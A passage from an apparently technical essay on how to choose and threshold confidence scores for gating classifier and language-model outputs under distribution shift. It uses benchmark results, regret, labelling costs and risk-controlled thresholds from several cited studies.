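With 100 datasets, A is almost certainly better on average, but B still has a 23% chance of being clearly better on the next one. The average lead would have to be at least 1.64 standard deviations, or 3.3 points here, for the chance of any reversal to fall below 5%.

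A is still the better choice if nothing else is known about the new dataset, because always choosing A has an average regret of about 0.4 points, compared with 1.4 for always choosing B. The 31% is a reason to test both methods on the new data if possible.

Some of the variation between datasets may be noise, because each lead is measured on a limited number of test items with a limited number of training runs. If each measured lead has a standard error of 1 point and the measured leads have a standard deviation of 2, the true leads have a standard deviation of √(4 − 1) = 1.7. The chance of a true reversal is then 28%.

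Operators can do better if they know something about the new dataset. Suppose half of the tested datasets are familiar data, where A leads by 2.6 points on average, and half are new-class shifts, where B leads by 0.6. Within each half, the lead has a standard deviation of 1.2. Across all datasets, A's lead again has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.

| | Familiar data | New-class shift |
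|---|---|---|
| Average lead of A | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| Chance that B wins on a new dataset | 2% | 69% |

An operator who expects familiar data can choose A with little risk, while one who expects new classes should choose B, even though A is better on average.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) applies this approach to language models. It lets each model's estimated quality depend on features of the prompt and calculates rank intervals for each kind of prompt. In about 55,000 human comparisons, the estimated order of five models changed with prompt length. The intervals widened for long prompts, and beyond a certain length the data no longer supported an order for several of the models.

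### Benchmark datasets are not a random sample

The 31% is correct only if the new dataset comes from the same population as the tested ones. Foucart and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the test cases are a random sample of all possible cases, and note that organizers of real competitions typically don't verify it. The population of datasets is hard even to define, because nobody has a list of all the hospitals, cameras and new classes that a classifier might encounter. Researchers also mostly use datasets that are public and already labeled.

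The choice of datasets can also favor a method. Demšar simulated this by drawing sets of 10 datasets from a collection of 40, making datasets on which one method did better more likely to be drawn. In some of these simulations, a dataset on which the method led by 5 points was about twice as likely to be drawn as one on which it trailed by 5. Demšar notes that researchers choose datasets by other criteria and that selecting them by their results would be cheating. But a method's inventors may develop it on certain datasets and then report results on similar ones, which could have much the same effect.

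Selecting favorable datasets can create a large apparent lead. Suppose two methods are equally good on average, but one's lead over the other varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 2 points. Researchers who test 20 datasets and report the 10 most favorable to one method would find an average lead of about 1.5 points. This lead would usually be highly significant, because the selection also reduces the variation among the reported results.

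Datasets in a benchmark can also be near copies of each other. FD-Shifts tests one SVHN classifier with images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet added, and Mahalanobis beats the MSP by 3.9, 4.0 and 2.0 errors per 1,000. All three tests share the classifier and the same SVHN images. If they were treated as separate datasets, the margins' mean of 3.3 and standard deviation of 1.1 would put the chance of a reversal on a new dataset well below 1%. But when the classifier is trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are added, the MSP beats Mahalanobis by 404 to 410.

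## Can a benchmark justify the choice of score for a deployed system?

An operator has to choose a score even though benchmark datasets are not a random sample of future data. The operator can use a simple baseline everywhere, use the benchmark winner for the kind of shift they expect, or trust only labelled data from the deployment. Each of these policies depends on an assumption about future data.

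### The simple baseline everywhere

This policy adds no overhead and works well for many image classifiers. In the FD-Shifts tests with a transformer, the plain MSP stayed close to the best score on familiar data and under covariate shift, but it could fall well behind under new-class shift. The policy is therefore suitable only if inputs from new classes will be rare or the extra errors on them are tolerable.

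It also assumes that the baseline works for the model in use. For generated answers, the nearest equivalent of the MSP is the probability the model gives to its own words. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) tested this baseline on a model that answers questions about images. The baseline had a worse AURC on all five test datasets than a small model trained to predict whether an answer is right. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, the baseline's AURC was 51%, compared with 44% for the small model. The baseline could not be used for two stronger models, o3 and Gemini-3-Pro, because their developers do not release word probabilities.

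### The winner for the expected shift

Here the operator must be able to identify the coming shift, and a method that performs best on benchmark examples of that shift must also perform best on the real one. Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) partly tested the second assumption in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*. They trained classifiers on retinal photographs from two eye hospitals in Bangladesh. Their system combines the predictions of three general networks with those of a specialist network that examines the optic disc, where glaucoma is visible.

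The best weight for the specialist depended on the data used to choose it. It was between 0.10 and 0.30 on held-out photographs from the same hospitals, but between 0.95 and 1.00 on photographs from two other collections, RFMiD and JSIEC. The table shows how these choices performed on familiar images and on four further glaucoma datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of two percentages, the share of diseased eyes classified correctly and the share of healthy eyes classified correctly, so guessing gets 50%.

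| Data used to choose the weight | Average weight | Accuracy, familiar images | Balanced accuracy, four other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 0.18 | 90.9% | 57.4% |
| None (fixed in advance) | 0.50 | 90.8% | 59.4% |
| RFMiD and JSIEC | 0.97 | about 87% | about 63% |

Photographs from other cameras were a better guide to further new cameras than familiar photographs were. But an operator who prepared for a new camera that never arrived would lose more than three points of accuracy. The evidence is limited because Sourav and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing the other results, and they chose between diagnoses rather than confidence scores.

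A category such as "new hospital" can also be too broad. The DeVries score, for example, had opposite results at two new skin clinics. Even within the right category, the method that performs best on average can be outperformed on the next dataset.

### What labels from the deployment would cost

The third policy uses benchmarks only to find candidates and lets labelled outputs from the deployment decide between them. Suppose two scores have the same review budget. Errors that both scores catch or both miss don't affect the comparison, so it depends on the errors that only one of them catches. If the scores are equally good, these errors should split about 50/50. If the better score catches a share p of them, the number needed to detect this with 80% power at the 5% level is about

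n = [1.96 · ½ + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − ½)²

For a 60/40 split, n is 194. If 5% of outputs are wrong and the scores disagree on a fifth of those, only one output in 100 is informative, so the operator has to label about 19,400 outputs. The table shows how many labels are needed for other splits. Its last column assumes the two gates make different decisions on 10% of outputs.

| Split | Informative errors needed | Outputs to label | Difference in silent failures per 1,000 outputs | Labels if only disagreements are labelled |
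|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 783 | 78,300 | 1 | 7,830 |
| 60/40 | 194 | 19,400 | 2 | 1,940 |
| 70/30 | 47 | 4,700 | 4 | 470 |
| 80/20 | 20 | 2,000 | 6 | 200 |

Small differences between scores take many labels to detect, but they also matter less. With a 60/40 split, an operator who handles 10,000 outputs a year would have to label almost two years of outputs to avoid 20 silent failures a year. An operator who handles ten million outputs a year would avoid 20,000 failures a year with the same number of labels.

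The last column is lower because only errors that one gate accepts and the other withholds are informative, so the other outputs don't need labels. If one of the scores is in use, staff already label half of the remaining outputs, because they review whatever the current gate withholds. In the 60/40 case, that leaves 970 accepted outputs to check. The operator can't skip these, because they contain the errors that only the new score would have caught.

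Labelling fewer outputs does not save time, because 19,400 outputs still have to pass through the system, which takes about nine months at 500 a week. If the shift was a new camera, the clinic will have used the camera for nine months before knowing which score suits it, and longer if the true diagnosis depends on a later test. The third policy therefore relies on the assumption that the coming months will resemble the labelled ones. This is a weaker assumption than the benchmark requires, but it would fail if there were another shift.

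Monitoring may not give enough warning either. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines shifts in which the inputs look the same but the correct outcomes change. With 2,000 checks, monitoring detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time.

Small test sets rarely contain enough disagreements. In the retinal study, the general networks and the specialist disagreed on only 23 to 31 of about 320 familiar images, and the general networks were right in about two thirds of these cases. By the formula above, detecting a two-to-one split takes about 69 disagreements.

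### A score can keep its rank while its threshold fails

Choosing a score and setting its threshold are separate decisions. Failure AUROC compares outputs within the same dataset, but a threshold carried over from old data compares new outputs with old ones. Suppose a new camera raises every confidence score by 0.1. The order of the new outputs and the failure AUROC stay the same, but a gate with a threshold of 0.8 now accepts outputs that would previously have scored 0.7.

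Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested both decisions. In SIEVES, the answering model has to crop the part of the image that supports its answer. A smaller model then estimates whether the answer is right, whether the crop shows the right region, and whether the answer fits the crop. The confidence score is a weighted sum of the three estimates. The comparison method uses the same small model but trains it only to predict whether the answer is right.

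They set one threshold for each method on 3,695 answers from a weaker model and applied it unchanged to o3's answers on five other datasets. The thresholds maximized total value, with +1 for an accepted correct answer, −4 for an accepted error and 0 for a withheld answer, so accepting an answer has positive expected value if its chance of being wrong is below 20%. The table gives the error rate among accepted answers and the value per 100 questions.

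| Dataset | o3's error rate without a gate | Error rate, correctness only | Error rate, SIEVES | Value, correctness only | Value, SIEVES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | 14.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| HR-Bench-8k | 18.0% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.2 | 7.9 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 41.3% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| AdVQA | 27.6% | 13.8% | 13.2% | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| VizWiz | 53.1% | 15.4% | 16.9% | 1.4 | 1.3 |

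SIEVES has the higher value on four datasets and nearly ties on the fifth, so its advantage carries over fairly well. But its error rate at the same threshold ranges from 2.0% to 16.9%. An operator who had promised at most 5% errors would have broken that promise on AdVQA and VizWiz. When the penalty for an error was 100 instead of 4, both methods had a negative average value, so withholding every answer would have been better. Rodriguez and Rohrbach conclude that their results do not show that risk would be controlled on new data.

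The frozen threshold in the retinal study failed more severely. Sourav and colleagues set it on familiar validation images so that 95% of accepted diagnoses would be right. The table shows the results for the combined vote of the three general networks.

| | Familiar | JSIEC | RFMiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a gate | 90.9% | 77.3% | 57.5% |
| Coverage at the frozen threshold | 88% | 67% | 59% |
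| Accuracy of accepted diagnoses | 94.7% | 85.0% | 66.5% |
| Largest coverage with at least 90% accuracy | 100% | 52% | 14% |

The gate withheld more images from the new collections, but not nearly enough. A new threshold could not have fixed the problem on RFMiD, because the gate would have had to withhold 86% of the images to reach even 90% accuracy (last row). So the operator needed a better classifier or a better score.

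Sourav and colleagues also tried a correction that needs only unlabelled images from the new source. It estimates how common each disease is there, multiplies each class probability by the ratio of the new frequency to the old one, and rescales the results. This is valid if the frequencies have changed but the images within each class look the same, which may not be true if the new source uses a different camera.

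They measured the correction's effect by excess AURC (multiplied by 1,000), after restricting the predictions to the diseases shared with each collection. On JSIEC, the correction improved all eight systems and lowered the vote's excess AURC from 56 to 36. On RFMiD, it worsened six of the eight and raised the vote's excess AURC from 58 to 85. Without labels, an operator would not know whether the correction was helping or hurting.

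### Risk-controlled thresholds

Operators can also set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. *ShiftGuard* describes a simple version of the procedure:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
2. Apply each threshold to a labelled calibration set and count the accepted outputs and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate for each threshold, with an allowance for testing many thresholds.
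4. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the limit, choose the one that accepts the most outputs.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with a 5% limit on the error rate among accepted predictions, the entropy-based gate accepted 846 of 1,000 calibration images, of which 15 (1.8%) were misclassified. The upper bound on the error rate was 4.0%, higher than the observed rate because the procedure accounted for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. On the test images, 2.1% of accepted predictions were wrong.

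Small calibration sets make the guarantee hard to obtain. Even if all m accepted images are correct, the bound is at most 5% only if 0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05/315, which requires m ≥ 171. With 250 calibration images, a score must place at least 171 of them above the threshold with almost no errors. Entropy met this requirement and accepted 71% of the test images. A score based on the distance to the predicted class's center did not, so its gate had to withhold every image.

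The guarantee holds if the calibration data and future data are independent draws from the same population. After a shift, it no longer covers the population the operator serves. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), several scores for language models ranked errors almost identically. Under shift, however, on one small model, the MSP exceeded a 10% risk limit three times as often as a learned score did. Even the best rules exceeded it in two or three of 27 tests.

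Procedures also differ in what they guarantee. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) explains that conformal risk control limits the expected risk, while other methods keep the risk below the limit with a stated probability. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested conformal risk control after changing the mix of easy and hard questions. With a limit of 10%, one model had an average risk of 9.9% but exceeded the limit in nearly half of the trials. Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty controlled the risk for two of three models, but an operator must know each question's difficulty to use them.

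If only the inputs have changed, reweighting the calibration data can restore the guarantee. Each output gets a weight equal to how much more common its kind of input is in the new data. The price is precision. Suppose a kind of image that made up 10% of the calibration data makes up 90% of the new data. These images get a weight of 9 and the others a weight of 1/9, so 1,000 labels are worth only about 123:

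effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ² = 1,000² / 8,111 ≈ 123

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) likewise warns that large weights may require larger calibration samples. An operator also has to estimate the weights, which adds a source of error.

*Available Guardrails* shows how much such repairs can reduce coverage. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, the share of accepted outputs that were correct fell to 75%. Exact reweighting raised it to 94% but reduced coverage to 46%. Reweighting cannot help when the inputs stay the same and the correct outcomes change, because every weight is then 1. Recalibrating on fresh labels restored the share to 91% after a 5% shift of this kind, but roughly halved coverage. After a 10% shift, the recalibrated gate withheld every output.

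*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), a study of power-grid safety checks, calibrates on a fresh labelled sample from the current conditions, so it doesn't have to estimate the unknown weights. However, this requires new labels after every shift.

### Does combining scores protect against the worst case?

An operator who can't predict which score will fail might combine several. Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport*, propose VecUQ-OT, which needs neither labels nor OOD examples. It computes several uncertainty measures for each in-distribution calibration input and treats them as the coordinates of a point. Optimal transport then matches these points to a simple reference distribution, minimizing the total squared distance. The method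 maps each new input to a position in the reference distribution and treats its prediction as more uncertain the farther that position is from the origin.

For images, they combined four measures. Three come from an ensemble: Bayes risk estimates the noise in the labels, excess risk estimates the error due to the model's limited knowledge, and total risk covers both. The fourth is the Mahalanobis score. The table summarizes their OOD AUROCs on nine pairs of datasets, with regret measured against the best of the five methods on each pair.

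| Measure | Average OOD AUROC | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| VecUQ-OT | 0.874 | 0.009 |
| Total risk | 0.872 | 0.008 |
| Bayes risk | 0.848 | 0.190 |
| Excess risk | 0.837 | 0.114 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.661 | 0.432 |

The combination is slightly better than total risk on average but no better in the worst case. It protects against choosing a bad component. For example, Bayes risk was the best measure when CIFAR-10 was familiar and SVHN was OOD, but an operator who chose it for that reason could have had a regret of 0.190 on another pair. That figure may exaggerate the danger, because it comes from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where three methods had an implausibly perfect AUROC of 1.000. Without this pair, the largest regret of Bayes risk is 0.036.

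The results for language models are similar. On nine combinations of model and task, VecUQ-OT, the method of Kotelevskii and colleagues, had an average prediction rejection ratio of 0.594, compared with 0.584 for its best component, a version of CoCoA. The largest regret was 0.035 for VecUQ-OT, 0.036 for CoCoA and 0.195 for sequence probability. VecUQ-OT therefore had a slightly better average than its best component, but its worst case was much better only than those of weaker components.

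A combination can also be worse than its best component. *ShiftGuard* used logistic regression to combine the MSP and entropy, with and without the distance score. Adding distance lowered the failure AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. Among the 5,000 most trusted test images, errors rose from 8 to 34. At the 5% risk limit with 1,000 calibration images, coverage fell from 85% to 81%, and with 250 images the combination could not meet the limit. These results come from one training run on familiar data, so they do not show whether the distance score would help under a shift.

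In SIEVES, Rodriguez and Rohrbach averaged the coverage possible at seven error limits between 1% and 30%. On held-out data from the training source, SIEVES reached 26.6% and the correctness-only method 26.7%, so a benchmark from that source would have given no reason to add the estimates about the crop. But on the five other datasets, SIEVES reached 27.0% and the correctness-only method 24.1%.

SIEVES also did better in the worst case. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, its AURC was at most 0.9 percentage points worse than the correctness-only method's and up to 2.3 points better. The added estimates may help because they concern the evidence for the answer, whereas the distance in *ShiftGuard* is a general measure of how typical an image is.

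Combining scores still requires a choice, because someone has to set the weights. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) concludes that the right weight for its two measures depends on the dataset. In the retinal study, a fixed weight of 0.5 was a reasonable compromise between the general networks and the specialist. On familiar images, this combination was more accurate than either alone, with the specialist 3.8 points behind. On the new datasets, the specialist alone was the most accurate, with the combination 3.3 points behind and the general networks 6.6 points behind.

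### What a benchmark should report

A benchmark can't predict which shift an operator will face, but it can show what each choice would cost under each kind of shift. A useful report would contain:

- results for every dataset, grouped by kind of shift, in addition to any overall average
- the average and largest regret of each score, and the condition that produced the largest
- the accuracy of the underlying model, so that readers can separate a better score from a better classifier
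- the confidence score and correctness of every output, so that operators can apply their own review budget and run paired tests
- coverage and selective risk at thresholds set on familiar data and left unchanged
- the data used to tune each score and to set the weights of any combination

*SHIFT-JEV* recommends reporting coverage together with the number of times a gate exceeds its risk limit, because a gate that withholds everything never exceeds that limit.

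The largest regret should be reported with the condition where it occurs, because a single result can determine it. Over all 23 FD-Shifts conditions, the plain MSP has a smaller largest regret than the dropout-averaged MSP or the Mahalanobis score, so an operator who doesn't know what shift to expect could reasonably choose it. For new-class shift alone, the dropout-averaged MSP looks safer, but the plain MSP would be safer there too if the doubtful iWildCam test with new species were excluded.
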